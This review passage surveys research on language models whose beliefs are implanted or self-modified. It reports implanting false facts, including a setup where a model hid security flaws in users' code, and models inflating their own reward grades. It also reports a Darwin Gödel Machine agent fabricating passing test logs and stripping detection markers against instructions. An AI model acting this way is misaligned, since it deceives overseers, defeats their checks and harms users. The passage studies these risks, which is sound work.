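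Under assumptions that exclude these difficulties, Demski and colleagues prove that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. The agent must know that its later self will follow the same rule and how good the later choice will be, but not what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned note that builds on their proof, allows the agent to estimate this value with some error. If the estimate is too low by at most ε, and their other assumptions hold, no modification can look better than the best alternative by more than ε. The note also gives conditions under which the average error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

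An agent whose average error shrinks towards zero can still make occasional large errors, and a single modification can be permanent. Demski and colleagues expect some limits on self-modification to remain even in more realistic theorems, because an agent never finishes observing the consequences of a permanent change and so cannot learn from them how good the change is.

The results also leave out the most tempting edits. They assume that the agent's success depends on its behavior, not on how it thinks, so they exclude Emily's garden and the buyer who reads a seller's mind. They also use one set of probabilities, which no modification can alter, to evaluate every modification, as does the theorem of Everitt, Filan and colleagues.

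## Experiments on changing what language models believe

The theorems about self-modifying agents mostly leave out changes to beliefs, but researchers have made such changes to real language models and measured how well they worked. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method for finding where a model's weights store a single fact and overwriting it. Newer methods change beliefs more thoroughly, though usually the researchers, not the model, choose the new beliefs.

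### Training on documents that assume a false fact

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described a way to implant a false belief by further training, or finetuning, a finished model. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They chose the false claims themselves. One was that cakes should go into the oven at 450°F, with frozen butter in the batter. For each claim, they proceeded as follows:

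1. They started from a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model summarised this description as a set of key facts and listed kinds of document that might naturally mention each one.
3. The language model wrote many documents of each kind, then revised them to make them more realistic and consistent.
4. The team trained the target model, usually Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 40,000 of these documents as though they were ordinary text from the internet.

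The finetuned models readily adopted false versions of news events, such as a claim that twelve countries bid to host the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were harder to implant. In the strictest test, the team showed a model both the true and the false account and asked which was more likely. The models chose the false account less often for less plausible categories of claim.

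A model could also use a false claim from its training in one test and reject it in another. After training on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cube in a physics problem, but it identified the inverse-square law as correct when shown both accounts.

In another experiment, the team implanted in a model the false belief that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to hide security flaws in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes added these comments, although it nearly always recognised the claim as false when it saw the claim beside the true account. This resembles acceptance more than belief, since the model acted on the claim but did not endorse it on reflection. Stating the claim in the model's instructions had the same effect, so implanting the belief was unnecessary.

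### How deep an implanted belief goes

These mixed results led to a more systematic study of what Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) call belief depth. In *Believe It or Not*, they implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. They compared finetuning on synthetic documents with a persuasive prompt (the best of 20 written by another model) and with AlphaEdit, a more recent technique for overwriting facts directly in the weights.

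They tested whether each model used the false fact in related tasks, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also tested whether the belief survived criticism, including four rounds of debate with a second model that argued against it.

To look inside the model, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true or false. If a probe that works on ordinary statements classifies an implanted falsehood as true, the model may be representing that falsehood the way it represents true statements.

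| Method | Does the model use the fact in related tasks? | Does the belief survive challenge? | Do ordinary probes classify the fact as true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Direct weight editing | Seldom | No | Seldom |
| Finetuning on synthetic documents | Usually | Usually, except for the least plausible facts | Usually, except for the least plausible facts |

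The results for prompting show that ordinary probes are weak evidence of belief. The probes classified the prompted claims as believed, but the models often gave up those claims in an argument. For a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model, and trained new probes on these and other facts to separate true from false. The new probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, even on topics outside the probes' training. They missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated shortly before.

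Even when a probe succeeds, the model may still believe the falsehood. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and the probes may have detected traces of this style.

The more plausible implanted facts do well on the four conditions for a lasting belief edit. They guide the model's actions in tasks unlike the training documents, so they work as beliefs. When Slocum and colleagues warned a model that it had just learned something false and told it to reason from first principles, its belief weakened only slightly. By contrast, a Credamite who accepts a similar report about himself usually loses the belief. The method also worked on models that knew about it, which makes it more like a belief pill than like ordinary testimony.

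The team implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Having it reason at greater length made little difference. In one case it wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Models that reached a conclusion early in their reasoning rarely reversed it.

It is less clear how well the beliefs withstand later evidence. In debates, the finetuned models often tried to convert their opponents, but an opponent's arguments are only one kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues warned that an agent that repeatedly meets contrary information while working might gradually correct an implanted belief, a possibility they had not thoroughly tested. Stubbornness in debate is also ambiguous evidence of belief, because a state that no argument could change would be closer to a fixed assumption than to a belief.

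### Fit with the model's other beliefs

The hardest condition to meet is that the new belief fit the model's existing ones. A model taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, would also need a consistent belief about whether a year still lasts 365 days. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on descriptions of whole imaginary worlds, partly so that the documents would cover such questions. In some cases the new belief then changed beliefs about loosely related subjects. A model that had learned the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

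Direct weight editing lacked this advantage. To use it, the team had to break each description into single-sentence facts, and the edited models often adopted one consequence of the false claim without the others. Even with thousands of consistent documents, the models' beliefs in the least plausible facts remained fragile. Bennett's volunteers failed for a similar reason, since their chosen beliefs conflicted with too many of their other beliefs.

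*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, looked more directly at how a new belief spreads to others. For example, if a model is trained on documents reporting that a new planet was discovered in 2025, one can check whether it also expects new astronomy textbooks in 2026. The post found that a model with 3 billion weights adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion weights mostly left unrelated beliefs alone, but did not always adjust the related ones enough.

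A change in a model's broader outlook can also spread beyond the topics it was trained on. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The models' views shifted less on questions further removed from those conversations, but the training still affected their behavior on a test of gender bias.

A model's beliefs about itself can also change how it behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to exploit flaws in its reward. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behaviour, but it became more or less common depending on what they claimed. The experiments were preliminary, and the researchers again chose the claims. An agent that chose its own might likewise become more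 careful by describing itself as careful, which would make the description partly self-fulfilling.

### False facts on request

Finetuning on synthetic documents requires a new round of training for each set of false facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact they wrote in a special field of its prompt. They had a language model invent about 10,000 false facts, then trained Qwen3-8B on documents that assumed these facts were true. Before each document, they placed a field stating the fact it assumed. They then filled the field with facts that had not appeared in training, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

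A model passed the main test if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the field as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original model passed 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. The trained models sometimes invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the truth as outdated.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief that the model did not express. At each of the model's middle layers (stages of computation), they translated its activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones.

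The beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary finetuning when the user objected that reliable sources disagreed. The method also worked less well for made-up recent events, which the model tended to attribute to the prompt because it had no earlier knowledge of them.

However, the new method did less unintended damage. The researchers asked models whether things were real or fictional, using real entities, well-known fictions such as Hogwarts, and invented names. Models that had learned a single false fact through ordinary finetuning became worse at telling these apart, while the model with the special field kept most of the original model's ability. An agent that edited its own weights might lose this ability and might not notice afterwards.

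An agent with permission to write in this field would be much like the program that keeps its beliefs in a file. It could adopt a claim by writing one sentence and drop it by deleting the sentence, without more training. But unless the software deleted the sentence automatically, the agent would have to do so while the sentence was still influencing it. Sutradhar and Roger wrote the facts themselves rather than letting their models choose, and intended the technique for safety tests.

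### Models that write their own training data

Some models take part in changing their own weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a system in which a model writes text and then learns from it. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage and asked it to list the passage's implications. They finetuned a copy of the model on the list, then asked the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The share of correct answers served as the reward.

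To teach the model to write more useful lists, the researchers had it write five lists for each of 50 passages and kept the one for each passage that led to the best answers. They then trained the model to write lists more like the ones they kept, and repeated the process once. The gains on new passages were as follows.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
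| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list by the larger model GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own list, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

Part of the gain may come from a better format. When the researchers asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways, it reached 49.4%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 55.6%.

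In a second experiment, the model chose how to train as well as what to train on. Llama-3.2-1B had to infer the rule behind each of a set of visual puzzles. It could decide, for instance, whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how large each change to its weights should be. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. The test was small: the model made five attempts at each of eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because a model of this size could solve them.

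*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. In practice, both papers let the model choose only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. In SEAL's passage experiment, the researchers also chose the subject and the questions, so the model decided how to phrase what it would learn but not whether to learn it.

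The reward in that experiment gives the model no reason to prefer pleasant falsehoods, because someone else's answer key determines the score. But the same procedure would reward the model for learning a falsehood if the passage and the answer key both contained it.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future version could write its own test questions and so learn from texts that come without any. But the model could then raise its score by writing easy questions, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker makes its observations easy to predict. A mistake in the text could also end up in both the lesson and the test.

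When the researchers used self-edits to update a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. They had not trained it to preserve what it already knew. A chosen belief might similarly fade as later training overwrote it, and installing it could damage true beliefs that the agent had meant to keep. Training therefore gives an agent much less exact control over its beliefs than a write command gives over the contents of a file.

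### When a model's own grade sets its reward

SEAL's models could not change their own scores. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting studied what happens when a model can. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news articles in a sentence. They compared three arrangements:

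- An outside measure of quality set the reward, and the model gave no grade.
- The model graded its own answer, but the outside measure still set the reward.
- The model graded its own answer, and its grade was the reward.

When Llama set its own reward for writing summaries, that reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, but the summaries scored only about 0.05 on an outside measure. Under outside rewards, they scored about 0.20. The model had learned to give itself high marks and had mostly stopped doing the task. Mistral also inflated its grades, but it still got about 75% of its sums right.

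Africa and Ting defined grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not, so more than half of it appeared even when inflating the grade earned no reward. The 0.55 figure may be too high, because the outside score compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words.

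Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguity makes inflation more tempting, which would fit the finding that people's wishes influence them most when the evidence is unclear. But a model that always gives itself full marks has an inflation of 1 minus its accuracy, so if it classified 80% of the reviews correctly, its inflation could not be higher than 0.20.

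A high grade could mean that the model believes its work is good, that it represents the work as poor but misreports this, or that it has a habit of writing a high number whenever it is prompted for a grade. The last explanation is the simplest, because the training directly strengthened whatever grades had brought a high reward. To find evidence of belief, researchers would need to check whether the same opinion appears in other tasks, such as choosing between the model's own summary and a better one, or betting on which a reader would prefer. Africa and Ting measured only the grades, so their experiment shows that a model can learn to tamper with its reward but not that it deceives itself in doing so.

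Sutradhar and Roger had the same difficulty when they rewarded particular conclusions. After training their model on documents, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for treating the false fact in its prompt as true without saying where the fact came from. The model then mentioned the source less often and held on to the false fact somewhat better when a user objected, but it did slightly worse than before on questions that assumed the truth.

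This reward might have deepened the model's belief, or only trained it to stop naming the belief's source. The team warns that having trained the model against their main test of belief makes that test harder to trust. They also note that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. A fluent argument for a rewarded conclusion is therefore poor evidence that the model has convinced itself.

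### Whether a model can notice tampering

A model that could detect changes to its own states would be harder to fool, whether someone else or its earlier self made the changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested a simple form of this ability in Claude models. To get a pattern for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought".

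With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It did so before writing the word, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything while the injection was plainly affecting it. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

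In the main experiment, Lindsey first told the model that its activations might contain an injected thought. The model had far more trouble when it was not told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports later experiments with a prompt similar to the main experiment's, which told the model that half the trials would contain an injected thought. An agent that had secretly edited itself would not be told to expect a foreign thought.

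In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own choice. Someone who altered both a model's output and its earlier activations could thus hide the edit by making the model take responsibility for text it had not decided to write.

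Smaller models can also retain traces of an injection that they do not report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped and asked it whether they had done so. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, hardly more than the 0.2% without an injection. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model might detect earlier changes to its activations, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Under some prompts, the signal was strong in the model's later layers but faded in the last few before it could affect the answer.

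The same explanation made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, so it does not help every model. In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told Qwen that they had changed its weights when they had changed its activations. Qwen performed about as well as when they told it the truth, which suggests that it could not tell which kind of change they had made.

All these experiments concern concepts, and having bread in mind is different from believing that bread is poisonous. An injected concept also stands out from the rest of the conversation, whereas a belief trained into the weights may be part of what is normal for the model. The closest test for beliefs is still the one in which Slocum and colleagues warned their finetuned models, and the warning did little to help them. Models may therefore detect some crude tampering with their thoughts but miss a well-made false belief.

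### Who chose the change

The experiments differ in how much they left to the model.

| Experiment | What the researchers chose | What the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted facts (Wang and colleagues; Slocum and colleagues; Sutradhar and Roger) | The false fact and how to implant it | Nothing about the edit |
| Self-written training data (Zweiger and colleagues) | The task, the reward and when to train | The training text or settings |
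| Self-grading (Africa and Ting) | The task and whether the grade set the reward | Its answer and its grade |
| Concept injection (Lindsey; Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | The concept and when to inject it | Its report |

One of Lindsey's experiments gave models a little more control by asking them to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations then contained more of that concept than when Lindsey told them not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about it had similar effects. The models could influence their own internal states on request, but this does not show that they can believe at will, since people can think about aquariums at will without being able to believe that they are in one.

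In none of these designs can a model choose whether to accept a false belief. Researchers could give it that choice by adapting the case of the agent at the bridge. They would give a model a risky project, evidence that the project will probably fail, and a tool for finetuning itself on documents that say it will succeed. They would also let the model test the project without penalty. In one version, the model's score would depend on how the project turned out, and in the other, on how well the model later expected it to turn out. If the model used the finetuning tool mainly in the second version, and then passed the tests of belief depth, it would have made itself believe something to get a higher score.

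Such a result would depend on how the model was trained. A model that had never received rewards for its own forecasts might ignore the opportunity, and one that had learned to keep its knowledge accurate might refuse even when the false belief earned a reward. Researchers would need to repeat the test on models with different training.

Wang and colleagues mention that current models, when asked, often express discomfort with learning false information. These answers concern what others might do to the models, and the models may only be repeating a common human attitude from their training data. It would be stronger evidence if a model gave up part of its reward to keep a belief accurate.

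## Agents that rewrite their own memory and code

Many agents outside the laboratory already change what they will later take to be true. They keep notes as they work, and an agent can act next week on a note it writes today. Some research systems go further and rewrite their own code or train their own weights.

### How a note becomes a fact

Claude Code, a programming agent, is a good example of writable memory. According to Anthropic's documentation for the product, it works roughly as follows:

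1. During a session, the model decides that something would be useful in a later conversation and writes it to a text file.
2. The next session starts with an empty context. The model no longer has the conversation or the test results that led it to write the note.
3. The software copies the start of the memory index, up to 200 lines, into the new context. The model can open more detailed notes when it needs them.
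4. The model reads the note along with everything else in its context and plans accordingly.

The note usually records a conclusion without the reasons for it. Suppose a programming agent sees the payment tests fail on a day when the test server is down, and notes that failures in these tests come from the server and do not matter. A week later, the server is working again, but the agent breaks the payment code and ignores the failing tests because of its note. Its records now contain a second failure blamed on the server, and when it next summarises them, it may write a firmer version of the same rule. The note also stops the agent from investigating the failures that would show it was wrong.

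In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term "error reproduction" for a possible process in which a faulty rule shapes what an agent does, the agent stores a record of its actions, and it then infers the same faulty rule from that record. Deleting the original rule may not help, because the records of the actions it shaped remain.

Errors can also spread without summarising, when an agent imitates its own past mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) demonstrated this with AgentDriver, a driving agent that looks up similar past cases before planning a path. Versions that stored the agent's own imperfect plans performed worse immediately than versions that stored the correct plans instead.

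### What current products let an agent change

Several products in use in 2026 let an agent write to its own memory, and some also let it edit a persona file, which describes its character and how it should behave. The *SOUL.md template* is the starting text for such a file in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers. It describes the file to the agent as "yours to evolve" and includes a request to inform the user of any change. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describes a stricter arrangement in Hermes Agent, where the agent maintains the memory files but the user writes the persona. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* covers NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

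| Product | Memory files | Persona or standing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The agent writes them, by default in local sessions | The user writes the main instruction file, and can ask the agent to add to it |
| OpenClaw | The agent writes daily notes, and a nightly process revises long-term memory | The agent may update its persona |
| Hermes Agent | The agent writes them, and the user can require approval first | The user writes the persona |
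| NemoClaw | The agent can update them when asked | The agent can update its persona when asked |

A user might well put an instruction such as "check claims before relying on them" in an agent's persona file. If the agent has write access, it could delete that instruction and so remove a small, written part of its commitment to evidence. The dispositions the model acquired in training would remain.

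In all four products, the agent changes text. None of these documents describes an agent updating its own model's weights. Some research agents do update their own weights. SEAL, for example, trains on text it has written, and researchers have tested the safety of several other systems before and after self-training.

### Misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm. The paper studies changes to the agent's model weights, memory, tools, and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to produce an answer).

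To test the first route, the researchers gave standard safety tests to models that had trained on tasks of their own making. Every model trained on self-generated data became less safe. In a longer run, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. An agent that operated a computer had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training itself, but did neither afterward. Safety declined even when the self-generated training data contained nothing openly harmful.

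To test memory, the researchers had a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and write down the strategies it had learned. With these strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, the agent refused far fewer requests for harmful code, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The next table shows three of the routes and the remedies Shao and colleagues tried. They gave the self-trained model a short round of safety training. They told the agent with memories to treat its memories as references, not rules. They added a safety instruction to the workflow step that chose among candidate answers.

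| Route | Measure | Originally | After the agent changed | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the three remedies restored the original level of safety. In the test of tools, the researchers inserted malicious code into popular software projects and offered them to agents. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the projects. An instruction to look for danger raised the refusal rate to 69.0%.

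These results mostly concern conduct, and an agent can stop refusing harmful requests without acquiring a false belief. In another experiment, which bears more directly on belief, the researchers wrote 40 case histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which certain actions had earned good feedback. They then gave agents a new request for which those actions were unsuitable. In one medical case, an agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the histories, but with them the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average, or 51.4% when told to treat memories as references. Since the researchers designed the histories to mislead, these figures measure the models' susceptibility, not how often such memories arise in practice.

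In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. Its conclusion may well have been true, since customers do like refunds. Its mistake was to treat the rating as a substitute for the interests of the business, which is closer to wireheading than to a false belief.

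### Keeping records and discarding conclusions

If stored conclusions cause trouble, an agent could store only what happened and work out the lessons afresh each time. In Doyle's terms, it would reconstruct its beliefs instead of storing them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou built such a system, called Anti-Persistence. It records each task, the agent's actions and the outcome. For a new task, it looks up similar records and, if this seems worthwhile, derives advice from them. It discards the advice when the task is over.

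They tested the system on household tasks described in text, online shopping and elementary science experiments, using three language models. Each agent did ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted tasks it had not practised.

| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary advice | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and conclusions | 49.3% |
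| Conclusions only | 49.0% |

In a more direct comparison, all the agents derived advice, but some stored it and others discarded it. The agents that discarded it succeeded more often in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

It is less clear that error reproduction explains the difference. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou marked a stored rule as suspect if the agent did worse on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most settings, rules that descended from suspect rules were more often suspect themselves, in one case by 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on difficult tasks, which would make those rules and their descendants look suspect even if none contained an error.

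The harm from any single wrong rule may also be small. In a separate test with 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without stored rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. The agent failed about one more task with incorrect rules than with none, so its main loss was the benefit that correct rules would have given it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that can edit its code can change how it uses its memory, which tools it has and how it checks its work. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a hypothetical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

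Their system starts with one simple coding agent and builds up an archive of its descendants. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent examines the logs of its own past attempts and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

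After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The improvements also helped when the researchers substituted a different language model. In another version of the experiment, the original agent made all the changes and progress soon slowed, so some of the gain came from agents becoming better at improving agents.

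Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle, because nobody has to prove that the new agent reasons soundly. It also allows temporary setbacks. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected those ancestors. But scores on a few dozen programming problems are weak evidence of whether an agent has become less honest or less careful.

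The system did not change the weights of its language models, and it could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Later systems loosened other restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of them, Live-SWE-agent, which modifies its own tools while solving a problem.

### The fabricated test logs

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the context became very long, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a command and its output, without running anything. In one case it produced a false log of software tests that showed them all passing. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a public account by one of the organisations behind the project, reports that this log became part of the agent's context and that the agent later took it as evidence that its code had passed.

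The agent had therefore changed its own later belief by writing a false record. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination, the usual term for a model confidently making things up, while Sakana AI presents it as an agent exploiting its reward. Hallucination seems the better description, because the main experiments scored agents on whether their code worked. A false log would not have raised that score, and might have lowered it by hiding a fault.

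The researchers then asked the system to fix the problem. They put special markers in the output of real commands so that a checking program could detect when the model imitated such output. Agents scored higher the less they did this. Over 150 rounds, some agents found real improvements. But one got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told it not to, so the checking program could no longer recognise fabricated output. This tampering misled the program, but there was no sign that the agent itself believed its record was clean.

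### Mistakes, drift and choice

An agent can form false beliefs for reasons that have little to do with wishing. The programming agent that blames the server makes an ordinary error, because it records what the evidence suggested at the time. The self-trained models became less safe through drift, a gradual change that no step was meant to produce. Rewards can distort an agent more systematically, as when high ratings taught the service agent to give refunds. Even then, the feedback reinforces whatever happened to succeed, and the agent need never consider which belief it would be good to have.

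To choose a false belief deliberately, an agent would have to regard a claim as false or poorly supported, install it anyway because it wanted to believe it, and later rely on it. None of the cases that Shao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, or Wang, Panaganti and Zhou report meets this description. But the researchers were not looking for such cases, so their results are only weak evidence that none has occurred.

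The fabricated log is the closest case to believing at will, since the agent both wrote the false record and later relied on it. But evidence is missing that the agent knew the tests had not run and wanted to believe otherwise. Sakana AI remarks that the model seemed to know it should run the tests, but a model can know this and still mistake a log it made up for a real one. Researchers could look for signs in its activations that it represented the log as false while writing it. They could also check whether it fabricated logs more often when it was rewarded for a confident opinion of its work.

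Most working agents have little reason to deceive themselves in this way. A coding agent that succeeds only if its program runs gains nothing by believing in tests that never happened, just as an agent that wants to cross a bridge safely gains nothing by making itself confident. But an accidental false belief can do as much damage as a chosen one, and the same safeguards apply to both.

### Safeguards

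Munroe argues that people cannot believe something just by deciding to, because their minds check where a thought came from. OpenClaw's *memory architecture* describes a similar check for memories. The software labels each entry as coming from the owner, from the agent's work on the owner's material, from an untrusted source such as a web page, or from the system's own routine messages. It keeps these labels in a database that the language model cannot alter by writing text. Untrusted entries cannot enter the long-term memory file, however often the agent looks them up.

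As of July 2026, the check had gaps. If the owner asked a question and the agent answered it from a web page, the software gave the answer the same trust level as the owner's words. It also trusted anything a person or program wrote directly into the memory files. The check was mainly a defence against outsiders. Conclusions the agent drew from its owner's material could still enter long-term memory, so the labels would not stop an agent from misleading itself.

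OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes how notes enter long-term memory. Every night, by default, a background process ranks recent notes using six signals, such as how often the agent retrieved a note, how many different questions led to it and how recent it is. None of the six measures whether the note is true. The false note about the test server might rank high, because the agent would retrieve it whenever the payment tests failed. The software does limit this kind of reinforcement by marking a stored fact as recalled when the agent recalls it, so that the fact cannot enter memory again as though it were new evidence.

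Other rules make bad changes easier to find and undo. The language model decides which entries to add, merge or replace, but ordinary code writes the new file from the original notes and includes a reference to each source. The software saves the previous version first, and by default rejects a revision that would remove more than a quarter of the existing entries. Anthropic's Claude Code dates its memory files so the user and the model can both see how old a note is. Nous Research lets users of Hermes Agent require approval before the agent saves anything.

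An append-only log offers stronger protection. An agent can add entries to it but not change or delete old ones, so it cannot erase the evidence that it once thought otherwise. The records that Anti-Persistence accumulates and the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine work in much the same way. But old entries can mislead if nothing marks them as out of date. Models that see both old and new statements of a user's preferences often answer from the old ones, so OpenClaw replaces them.

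There is some evidence that such measures help. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive had preserved every change to the code, which allowed researchers to discover the missing markers. Agents also cheated less often when they could not see the program that checked for fabricated output. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou had a second model, GPT-5.5, assess each new rule before an agent could store it, which raised success on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, so approved rules can still do harm. OpenClaw's documents describe how its safeguards work but give no measurements of how well they protect users.

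A person cannot switch off the limit on believing at will, but an agent may be able to remove a safeguard it can access, as the removal of the markers showed. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a sandbox and kept the archive and the choice of parents outside the agents' control. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some other systems, such as Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. For such agents, a log or test can serve the same function as the human limit only if it is on a system the agent cannot write to.
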